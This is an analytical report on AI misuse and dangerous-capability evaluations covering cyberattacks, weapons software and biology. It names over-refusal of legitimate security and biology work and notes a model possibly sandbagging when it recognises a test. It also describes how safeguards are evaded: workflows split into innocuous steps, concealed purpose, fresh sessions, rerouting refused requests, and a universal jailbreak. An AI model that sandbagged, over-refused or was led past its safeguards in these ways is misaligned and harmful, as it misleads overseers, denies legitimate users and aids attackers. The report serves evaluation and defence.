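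Irregular's results are stronger evidence of a large increase in ability than of Astra reaching the Critical level. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and broke into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's standard for "fully hardened" may be stricter than the standard for "hardened" in OpenAI's threshold. Zero Energy later provided independent evidence of novel attacks on a hardened target, one of the two ways to reach Critical, though on a simulated network with no defenders. A Critical rating obliges OpenAI to add safeguards, so the company has some incentive not to give one lightly. Treating Astra as Critical was prudent, even though the public evidence does not quite establish that it meets the threshold as originally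 worded.

### Whether a model refuses

These results show what a model can do when it does not refuse the operator. AISI ran Zero Energy without the safeguards that customers encounter, so a criminal with an ordinary account would not get the same success rate.

OpenAI measures refusal partly with jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards. It reports that on its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so about a fifth as many got through with Astra. These figures do not measure how often the models refuse requests made without a jailbreak.

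An attacker can also try more than once. If five attempts had independent chances of success, at least one would succeed 93% of the time with Sol and 36% of the time with Astra. But the same weakness may let every request through, in which case the average refusal rate is a poor measure of what a determined attacker can achieve.

AISI found a weakness of this kind in GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks for agents. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version was effective. OpenAI says it has since trained Astra to refuse more robustly and worked to counter universal jailbreaks. The 91.5% figure is OpenAI's own, and even with a high average, a single method could still work every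 time.

Refusals hardly affected AISI's tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, mainly when it involved reverse-engineering a program, but AISI got the work done anyway.

### Refusing a request and refusing a workflow

Each step of a harmful workflow can look like ordinary work. Administrators routinely list the machines on a network, check for weak passwords and copy databases. An intruder can use the same three steps to steal data. A model that judges each request separately may have no reason to refuse any of them. Zhuo and colleagues argue that this defeats both refusal training and filters that check individual prompts or answers for harm. They add that safety training designed for single exchanges is still poor at detecting malicious behaviour in long ones.

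T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, trace the problem to the assumptions behind existing safeguards. Developers designed most of these safeguards for chatbots that answer one message at a time, produce only text and work under human supervision. An agent that tests networks meets none of these conditions, and it also reads material from the systems it attacks, which may contain false information. The survey mainly covers attacks on such agents, but the same mismatch applies when the operator is the attacker.

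A refusal rate also gives every request equal weight. Suppose an agent completes 11 steps of a 12-step workflow and refuses the last. The refusal achieves little if the operator can do that step by hand or work around it, as in the Central African propaganda operation, but it stops the project if the operator has no other way to finish.

Long workflows can also help the developer, because they give the agent more chances to recognise misuse. If the agent had an independent 5% chance of stopping for good at each of 32 steps, it would stop before the end about 81% of the time. This protection depends on the agent remembering why it stopped. An operator who can start a new session may get a model with no record of the earlier refusal, and dividing the work among several agents may leave none of them with enough context to see the harm.

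A better test would give an agent a harmful goal in a simulated environment and record how much of the workflow it completed. Cyber ranges already divide attacks into steps that testers can count. If an agent completed 28 of 32 steps with its safeguards off and 6 with them on, the difference would measure the safeguards' effect on the whole attack. Testers would need to repeat this for each way of using the model, such as a coding agent that works through files and commands or a computer-use agent that looks at a screen, clicks and types. A model that refuses a request in a chat window may not recognise the same task when it is spread over a series of screens.

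### Refusing legitimate security work

A model that refused everything would score 100% on OpenAI's jailbreak tests and be useless to defenders. Security work is dual use, meaning that it can serve legitimate or harmful ends. Someone hired to test a company's network has to do much of what an attacker would do. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, so refusing to help them weakens security as well as being inconvenient.

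Even a low rate of mistaken refusals can affect many people, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose 1% of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a model refuses 91.5% of those and 2% of the legitimate ones. It would correctly refuse 915 requests and wrongly refuse 1,980, so about two-thirds of its refusals would be mistaken. Halving the mistaken refusals would let through 990 more legitimate requests, but if the developer did this by loosening the model's rules, more malicious requests would also get through.

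Developers often cannot tell legitimate users from attackers by the wording of a request. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused tasks from AISI, a government body that was testing it for safety, but a criminal could have sent the same requests. OpenAI therefore also considers who is asking, and its models refuse a wider range of cyber work for accounts it judges higher-risk. This allows it to be less strict with everyone else, but a security researcher whose legitimate work resembles an attacker's could face the stricter setting.

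## Conventional weapons engineering

An agent can attempt every stage of an attack on a computer network, which takes place entirely in software, but it can do only part of a weapons project, which has to end in a physical object. Missiles and armed drones still depend heavily on code. Guidance software works out where the vehicle is and steers it, simulations predict how a design will fly before anyone builds it, targeting software helps to decide what to hit, and test software looks for faults in the other software. Writing this code takes skilled engineers. Much of it can be tested quickly in a simulation, and this kind of quick check helps agents most.

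Materials, manufacture and field testing remain physical. Suppose a rocket project takes three years, one for software and two for building and testing. Even if an agent did the software instantly, the project would still take two years, a speedup of at most 1.5 times. But accurate simulation software can also shorten the physical work by reducing the number of test launches needed. If it halved the time for building and testing, the project would take one year, a threefold speedup. Working software also costs almost nothing to copy, so once developed, it could be installed in every weapon of the same type.

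In its September report, Anthropic described six cases of people using Claude for conventional weapons work: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. All six come from the company's own investigations. Press reports such as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) repeat its findings and add no independent evidence about the weapons.

### A missile cell in Yemen

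GTG-87001, a cell in northern Yemen, was running three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle.

The cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. It ran several instances at once: one wrote code, another did research, and a third reviewed the first one's code. Sumner divided the work in a similar way when he moved Bun to Rust, but he also had a million automatic checks on the result. The cell had simulations and, for the rocket, at least one launch. A reviewing agent can find mistakes in code, but without flight data it cannot tell whether a simulation matches the real rocket.

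For the guided rocket, the agents adapted open-source flight software to the cell's hardware, wrote and tuned control code, and ran flight simulations. Their work on the ballistic missile seems to have been limited to computer work. Outlook India's *How A Yemen-Based Houthi Weapons Cell Used Claude To Develop Missile Software?* lists trajectory simulations, improvements to the control algorithms, and modelling meant to reduce the need for physical tests.

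The cell already had access to its hardware, expertise in it and somewhere to launch a rocket. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but the members hid the purpose of their work and got other requests through.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since within hours members turned to Claude again to work out why. Anthropic does not say whether the software or the hardware was at fault, or whether Claude found the cause. It has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. A single failed launch is weak evidence of how close the cell was to success, because experienced rocket makers also lose test vehicles.

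Anthropic banned the accounts, which ended the cell's access to the agents, and shared information with public and private partners. By then the cell had used the agents to build an offline simulation toolkit, which it can still run without Claude or commercial engineering software.

Anthropic did not name the group. *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), an analysis from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, places the cell in Houthi-controlled territory and treats it as part of the Houthis, the armed movement that holds much of northern Yemen. This attribution is plausible but inferred from location. GNET also calls this the first publicly documented case, at this scale, of a non-state group replacing an engineering team with a commercial coding agent to make ballistic missiles more precise and extend their range. Anthropic's account supports the claim about replacing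 engineers but does not show that any missile became more precise or flew further.

### A drone swarm

GTG-27005 was probably a small team of freelancers in Russia. In mid-May 2026 they began a project to build a swarm of autonomous attack drones, each of which would fly into its target and explode. Claude Code wrote and tested the software and saved it directly into the team's project files. The software covered coordination between the drones, target recognition, the final approach, and locating enemy drone operators.

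The team designed the swarm to kill without human approval. A small language model on each drone could select targets, including people, and trigger the detonation. The drones' autonomy is separate from the coding agent's. Claude helped write the software but would not have flown the drones. Banning an account can stop further development but does not disable drones that carry their own model.

The freelancers supplied their own development boards, small computers of the kind a drone carries, and a simulator, and they rented a machine for training models. They used combat footage from Ukraine to train a system to tell "enemy" from "friendly" equipment. Anthropic believes they had ties to a regional university. They also claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and two state technology programmes, which Anthropic could not verify.

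They tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real boards. Anthropic reports no flight or attack by the swarm. The project had gone beyond a paper design, but the hardest questions were still open, such as whether the drones could coordinate under jamming or recognise a target through smoke.

The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so anyone reviewing those eight would have seen a normal software business.

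### Three projects in China

GTG-17001 was working on a system to protect ships from torpedoes. Claude drafted a specification for the software that aims and times the response, a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, and a comparison with American systems based on public information. It also wrote parts of the software and a plan for testing them. After each draft of the proposal, the user had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer and then revised the text to address the criticism. Anthropic believes that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to sell to the navy. If so, the user already had an organisation able to build the system. It is not known whether the proposal was approved.

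GTG-17002 produced more software, using Claude's chat, coding and agent tools to help build about 16 modules for planning how to jam an opponent's radar and suppress its air defences. The user took the suite through 12 versions and, partway through, changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The user also connected a self-hosted model to the suite, so part of the work could continue without Claude. The suite could rank targets and assign jamming aircraft to them, but Anthropic does not report that any military unit adopted it. Its accuracy would depend on data about real radars, which the user may not have had.

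GTG-17003 used Claude to gather intelligence on directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with microwaves or lasers. The user, who claimed to lead a team of three, had Claude search public sources, try to identify one component and its supplier, and draft briefings for senior Chinese officials. One report was 23 pages long. The user's methods suggest they already had professional training in intelligence, and they had access to more than a dozen databases. Anthropic does not say whether the identification was correct.

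Much of the work for GTG-17001 and nearly all of it for GTG-17003 was research and drafting. Both cases are closer to advice than to an unattended campaign, and they mainly show that Claude can save a defence analyst or a proposal writer a lot of time.

### A procurement scheme made of ordinary requests

The user in GTG-27006, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, was buying goods with both civilian and military uses, including German-made magnetic sensors, several thousand solar wafers for spacecraft, and oxygen systems for aircrew. Claude and a set of browser agents did most of the office work. The user already had the job, the customers and some of the trading contacts.

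| Request to Claude | Why an honest buyer might ask | What it contributed here |
|---|---|---|
| Find distributors in another country | The maker has no local dealer | Found intermediaries for goods that Europe restricts |
| Draft a request for a quote in three languages | Suppliers speak different languages | Approached suppliers without revealing the real customer |
| Compare prices for about 40 items in a tender | Every purchasing office does this | Prepared purchases for government and defence customers |
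| Work out the cost of each stage of an import route | The buyer needs a budget | Priced an indirect route into Russia |

Anthropic describes such requests as "individually mundane", and a hospital's purchasing clerk might send all four. The harm came from how they fitted together and from a fact about the customer that most of them left out. The user stated the purpose elsewhere, in briefings to a director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A more careful user would have written those briefings without Claude, so a developer has to look for misuse across a whole workflow.

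The user secured a contract to build a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit and described one order as already shipped, but Anthropic could not confirm who would finally receive some of the goods. The case shows that an agent can help with physical materials as well as software, because it could help someone find and buy a sensor even though it could not manufacture one.

### Tests of finding people

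On the day it published the six cases, Anthropic also released results from its Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compares several Claude models with open-weight models from China, mainly Kimi K3.

In one test, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person and classify the people behind them. The 200 tasks used invented posts about protest movements in two cities. Mythos Preview did best. It took about 11 minutes to assess a typical set of 37,000 words, which a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read. Kimi K3 kept up with it on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind when the invented people took more care to hide.

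In another test, models had to locate 6,000 social media photographs without a search tool. The median error was 37 km for Mythos Preview, 181 km for Opus 5, and about 385 km for both Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The best players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a picture was taken, have a median error of 151 km, but they saw different images and could look around the scene.

The models' results differed less when they had to work out where people lived from a week of their posts. On old public tweets by 1,697 users, the median error was 20 km for Mythos Preview and 31 km for Sonnet 5. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 of the users within a kilometre of home. Most of those users had revealed their location by naming a street, a venue or a university building, and Anthropic attributed 23 of the hits mainly to luck.

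A location estimate that is off by 20 km is far too imprecise for aiming a weapon. It could still save an intelligence service much of the work of deciding where to look, and it could expose people who had been safe only because nobody would pay an analyst to search for them. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not test locating someone on a battlefield in near real time.

### Tests of drone software

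In the weapons tests, a model wrote flight software for a simulated small drone, launched the drone, studied the results and revised the code. In the main test, the drone had to use its camera and basic motion sensors to hit a vehicle. Each model had 12 launches per trial and five trials in each of nine settings. In another test, the drone dropped a payload, and a flight succeeded if the typical miss was under five metres.

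| Model | Hits on a parked vehicle | Hits on a vehicle at road speed | Hits across all nine settings | Successful drops on a moving target | Successful drops on a weaving target in gusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% | 76% | 28% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% | 77% | 4% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% | 69% | 7% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 53% | Almost none |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% | Less than half | Almost none |

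No model consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. In a test of navigation under interference, Opus 5 got about a third of its flights within five metres of the destination when satellite signals dropped out, while Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 ended up more than 100 metres away. No model coped with the hardest form of false signal.

Small differences in the table mean little. Each percentage comes from 60 launches, so Mythos Preview's 20% and Mythos 5's 17% on the moving vehicle are 12 hits and 10. Those 60 launches came from five trials of 12, and launches in the same trial share much of their code, so there were only five independent attempts at writing it. The gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, however, is too large and consistent to be chance.

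The scoring probably understates the quality of the finished software because it counts every launch, including the early ones when the model was still learning. A model that missed six times, fixed its code and then hit six times would score 50%, but a weapons team would care only about the final version. Opus 5 saved launches by first testing its code in a small drone simulation it had written, which no other model did. A real team could save rockets in the same way.

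The simulated world was much simpler than the real one, so success in it does not show that the same code would work on a physical drone. Anthropic calls the results a floor because the models had no internet access and no human partner. As with the cyber ranges, this is a floor on skill in the test, not on success in the field. The tests also do not measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a group could already do. Ukrainian drones already fly the last few hundred metres by machine vision, so a group able to obtain such equipment might gain little from a model that can write similar software.

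Anthropic reports "consistent progress", but the published scores compare a few recent models and do not follow the same tests over several years. The scores also do not rise consistently with general ability, since the Mythos models were better at locating photographs and Opus 5 was better at guiding drones. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence, said in an interview carried by Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that a year earlier the models would have been worse at improving a drone or a missile's software. His comparison fits the rapid growth in coding ability, though Anthropic both made the models and designed the tests.

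### Replacing engineers or speeding them up

On one reading of the cases, agents do the work of engineers for groups that could never have recruited any. GNET interprets the Yemen cell and the Russian freelancers this way, and thinks two unrelated cases suggest a wider pattern. Klempner (2026) argues more generally, in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, that a lack of ability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive, and that AI is starting to provide that ability. If so, agents would increase the number of actors, the first factor in the formula for expected harm.

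On the other reading, agents speed up groups that could already build weapons, so each group makes more attempts and perhaps has a better chance of success. Anthropic's own description supports this reading. Anthropic says that in the four weapons development cases, the actors used Claude on hardware they had access to and already understood. The actors in two of these cases appear to have worked in or for China's defence sector, and the freelancers had ties to a university. None of the six cases involves a beginner or a lone extremist.

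If the cell was Houthi, the group's history also suggests that software was not its main bottleneck. According to The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, the Houthis' most advanced weapons when they seized Yemen's capital in 2014 were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles. Over the next decade they acquired far more advanced, long-range weapons, mostly before coding agents existed. *Looking West*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports that securing supplies and money for the missile and drone programmes, especially from sources other than Iran, is a key objective for Houthi leaders. An agent could not have smuggled the parts for these weapons. The Houthis also govern territory and run their own missile programme, so they are a poor model for a small armed group that does neither.

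Both readings can be true of the same project. The Yemen cell had people who understood rockets but seems to have lacked people who could write the software, so the agents filled that gap. The freelancers attempted a whole swarm with a team that would once have been too small to try. On present evidence, agents mostly help capable groups do more with fewer people. A group with no previous weapons programme that used agents to produce something that worked would change that judgement, but no public case shows this yet. Failed attempts by beginners may be missing from the evidence, because a company is unlikely to include them among its most notable cases.

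### Lawful work and the developer's policy

States generally may develop missiles, drones and torpedo defences and hire software engineers to help, so the Chinese users probably broke no law of their own country. Anthropic banned GTG-17001's account for breaching its terms, which prohibit weapons design and exclude users in China. Whether work on torpedo defences counts as harmful depends on which country's warships they protect.

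The American armed forces have used the same models. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude for planning, targeting support and battlefield simulations. It did so hours after the Trump administration had ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. CSET's *US threatens Anthropic with deadline in dispute on AI safeguards* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the Department of Defense had been arguing over how the military could use Claude.

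Building a targeting tool can be legitimate work under a government contract in one case and misuse in another. Sanctions and export laws settle some cases, such as a purchase that evades trade controls. In other cases, the AI developer decides which governments to serve and which kinds of weapons work to allow. If a developer changed its policy to allow an allied navy's engineers to use its AI, its count of misuse cases could fall even though users were doing the same things as before.

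Anthropic has added classifiers to detect work on weapons and high-yield explosives, and it expects them to make mistakes because so much of the engineering is dual use. For example, code that holds a drone steady in the wind is as useful for spraying crops as it is for building a weapon.

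## Biological and chemical weapons

Code is only a small part of a biological or chemical weapon, whereas it makes up much of a guided weapon. Somebody has to obtain dangerous material, produce enough of it and release it. An agent at a computer can do the desk work, but it cannot carry out any of these steps by itself.

| Part of the project | What an agent can do | What still needs people or equipment |
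|---|---|---|
| Research and planning | Read the literature, plan the work, and write budgets and proposals | Choosing the aim and judging whether the plan suits the laboratory |
| Design and analysis | Write and run software, and interpret results | Producing the results |
| Materials | Search for suppliers and draft orders | Passing suppliers' checks and taking delivery |
| Laboratory work | Explain procedures and suggest why one failed | Practised hands and suitable equipment |
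| Production and use | Calculations and planning | Making, storing and handling the material without being hurt or caught |

Chemicals do not multiply, so an attacker who wants more victims has to make and deliver more of the weapon. When the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin nerve gas on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, it killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A disease that passes from person to person could do far more damage from a small release, so biological weapons stand out for the expected harm per successful attack. Most of the public evidence on AI and these weapons also concerns biology, and there is very little on AI agents in chemical weapons work.

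### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models scored very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps a beginner in a real laboratory.

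In a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The only training participants received was in safety and, for four hours, in how to use AI models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

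The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing without contaminating them. 68.8% of people succeeded at it with AI, compared with 55.3% without. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped a little, but it may not have helped at all.

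If three tasks each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, independently of one another, completing all three would become about 2.7 times as likely. In the pooled analysis, the estimated gain for the core sequence was only 1.3 times, again with a wide interval. A smaller combined gain would make sense if the same people tended to succeed or fail at every task.

### What the trial leaves open

Hong and colleagues planned their trial around success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer people finished, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The results make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

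The models used in the trial are also out of date. GPT-5 became available to participants only two weeks before the trial ended. In SecureBio's independent assessment, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newer model scored about 61% on a virology test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. That score is a reason to run another trial, but it is a poor guide to the result, because high scores on written tests also preceded this trial's disappointing result.

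Participants mostly asked a chatbot for help, averaging 23 prompts a day. They had particular trouble with molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), where the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. These were mistakes in desk work, and an agent that can run analysis software and check its own output might avoid many of them. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, or as an estimate for models with added scaffolds and tools.

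The trial was also easier than a real project would be for a beginner working in secret. The organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. The closest newer evidence, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), covers only work done on a computer. It found that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and even outperformed experts. AI seems to help novices much more with computer work than with laboratory work.

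A larger gain in laboratory skill would not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would become twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only a forecast, but it is consistent with the fact that a would-be attacker also needs materials, a place to work and the desire to attack.

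### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's September report describes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. The scientists got around the company's regional restrictions to access Claude.

| Subject of the research | What the safeguards stopped | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that could help the chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity | The grant application and all related requests | Later edited research documents |
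| How bird flu adapts to mammals | High-risk work on stronger models | Helped a weak model's user with study design, data analysis and editing |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Nothing | Drafted a complete grant application |
| Venom toxins as possible medicines | Very little | Helped build a catalogue and software for improving the molecules |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme | Very little | Helped with the research and wrote progress reports |

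Anthropic learned of the chikungunya application in May 2026, when the company's biological classifier blocked it. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. They had reached Claude through a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer had arranged for another company's model to receive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days and the research continued.

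The bird flu case is the best evidence that a safeguard can limit uplift. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks but used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic says neither model can do expert-level biology and describes their help as mainly clerical. The research plan was at a very early stage, although the group probably had samples of the virus.

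In the orthopoxvirus case, Opus 5, one of the company's strongest models at the time, wrote the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan for a funding application in about an hour. An experienced scientist might need weeks. This does not mean that a weapon could be developed much faster, because a funder still has to approve the project and a laboratory has to carry it out.

These people were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Each project had a plausible peaceful purpose. The orthopoxvirus research was meant to weaken the virus, which could help with vaccines, and the researchers on the venom project were looking for painkillers and antidepressants. Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries and withheld some technical details, partly because identifying the researchers could put them in danger.

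Some of the users hid information about their work. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of certain proteins vague in quarterly reports. Such secrecy could conceal a weapons programme, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to guard unpublished or state-funded work. Even a scientist who means no harm may be contributing to a weapons programme. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive.

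None of the five cases is proven misuse, because there is no evidence of harmful intent. Anthropic presents them as evidence that state-linked scientists are using its models for dual-use research, not as evidence of an imminent threat. It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

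Outsiders can check almost none of Anthropic's account of this research. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint applies more strongly here than to the cyber cases, some of which included network addresses that defenders could look for. Anthropic had good reasons to withhold the details, but readers have to trust its judgement of the research.

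### Novices copying and experts inventing

A novice who wants to copy a known biological weapon lacks basic knowledge and practical skill. AI can help such a person most by giving advice, which a chatbot can already do. An agent would make the calculations somewhat more accurate and could keep track of a plan over several months. Its ability to work for hours without supervision would matter less, since the novice would still have to do every physical step by hand.

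Agents that work autonomously help experts more than novices, although novices may benefit more from advice. An expert who wants to create something new usually has a laboratory and trained colleagues but is short of time, because each idea requires reading, design and analysis before and after the experiment. An agent can do much of this work overnight, for several ideas at once, and an expert can recognise when its answer is wrong. All five of Anthropic's cases involved trained researchers.

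AI is improving quickly at the desk work that experts do. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for biology and drug development, completed 61.3% of a set of tasks from practising scientists, compared with 44.0% for its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. On genomic data analysis, it scored 37.7%, up from 16.7%. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports these results, which OpenAI obtained in its own tests using the largest reasoning budget it tried.

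Inventing a new threat seems to be harder for AI. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards removed, would suggest dangerous ideas in response to short, open-ended prompts. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. The test imitated someone without specialised knowledge who was looking for an idea, so it is less reassuring about an expert who already has one and wants an agent to do the analysis.

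Anthropic designed its biological classifier mainly to keep novices away from known, potentially catastrophic weapons, so it let most of the venom and toxin research through. A stricter classifier would have blocked research into painkillers, and Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot separate legitimate research from misuse. It now favours giving the most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users.

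### Design software and automated laboratories

AI can reduce laboratory work by choosing better experiments, even if it performs none of them itself. When experiments take up most of a project's time, needing fewer of them can save more time than speeding up the desk work.

Choosing experiments well depends on learning from earlier results, and studies have disagreed about whether language models can do this. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) cites one study in which feedback from experiments made little difference to how well several models performed, and another in which sufficiently capable models benefited substantially. It tested a range of models on choosing which genes to examine next, with and without the results of earlier rounds, and found that models from several developers learned from those results. A system that used a language model for the early rounds and a specialised biological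 model for the later ones learned better than language models alone.

Specialised design software is also improving. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI helped to compose complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect and kill bacteria. It notes that relatively small models can do this if trained on the right biological data. A developer that monitors only its largest general models would therefore miss some of the relevant tools.

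Using biological AI tools has required considerable expertise, and agents are reducing that requirement. SecureBio asked agents to rebuild such tools from the scientific papers describing them, and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the published performance. General-purpose models can also do some of the design themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models designed new protein shapes using only reasoning and ordinary code. Proteins based on these designs showed signs of attaching to five targets in laboratory tests. But specialised models had helped to supply the sequences and select the candidates, and people at a partner company still had to make and test the proteins.

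The remaining step is to connect an agent to laboratory machines. Working with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, OpenAI used GPT-5 in building a framework to test how a model proposes laboratory experiments, analyses the results and revises its ideas. In November 2026, OpenAI reported a more ambitious test by Sequitur Research. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, a task that would have taken several weeks. It designed the experiment and had to operate the instruments, handle samples and recover from mistakes without human guidance after the start. Turner quotes OpenAI as saying it has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

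A fully automated process is still some distance away. The simulated laboratory was advanced and well resourced, and few attackers own anything like it. A simulation also leaves out problems that interrupt real work, such as blocked tubes and mislabelled samples. A real facility still needs people to buy materials and to load and repair the machines.

An attacker might instead order experiments from a commercial automated laboratory. The main obstacle would then be getting accepted as a customer rather than practical skill, provided that the laboratory's staff check customers and their orders. A state weapons programme with its own machines would not face this outside check.

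### Developers' decisions on thresholds

OpenAI first treated an agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the same summer as the laboratory trial. OpenAI said it did not have definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice, but still called for the safeguards. The trial suggests that OpenAI made this decision before AI had any large effect on what beginners could do, although participants used chatbots rather than ChatGPT agent.

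GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October 2026, is also rated High. It has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions on a test of hazardous biological knowledge (9.4% against 29.2%). OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer because refusals might conceal ability. By this method the model scored 85%, above an indicative threshold of 80%, and it passed the High mark in three of four evaluations. Infobae reports that only approved organisations can use the model, and that they must have a qualified person review its results before acting on them in an experiment.

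OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with separate evaluations for the High and Critical levels in biology. OpenAI rated both models High for biology and chemistry. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that scores fell slightly on the High-level biological tests and rose slightly on the Critical-level ones. He doubts that either model should be rated Critical but is not confident, partly because a model that recognises a test might hold back.

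SecureBio's independent tests support the decision, since they showed mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. Its most important finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external classifiers switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that companies make on synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests, as the versions with full safeguards had done throughout. Without an outside tester, OpenAI might have released a model that relied on its classifiers alone.

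Tests in 2025 clearly showed that Anthropic models such as Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can no longer rule out such help from today's models, so it restricts a wide range of dual-use biology on recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.

Neither company has shown that a model can help someone make a working weapon, and no ethical experiment could show it. The companies instead use substitutes such as written tests and harmless organisms, and add safeguards when they cannot rule out the danger. This is sensible when one success could kill a great many people, but legitimate scientists' harmless questions can go unanswered. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign biology prompts in October 2026 and 57% in early November.

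### Does practical skill still decide the outcome?

Sceptics argue that biology depends on tacit skill, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A written answer cannot easily teach someone what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Several findings from the trial support this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who had AI found it less useful as the weeks passed, and those who used it more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

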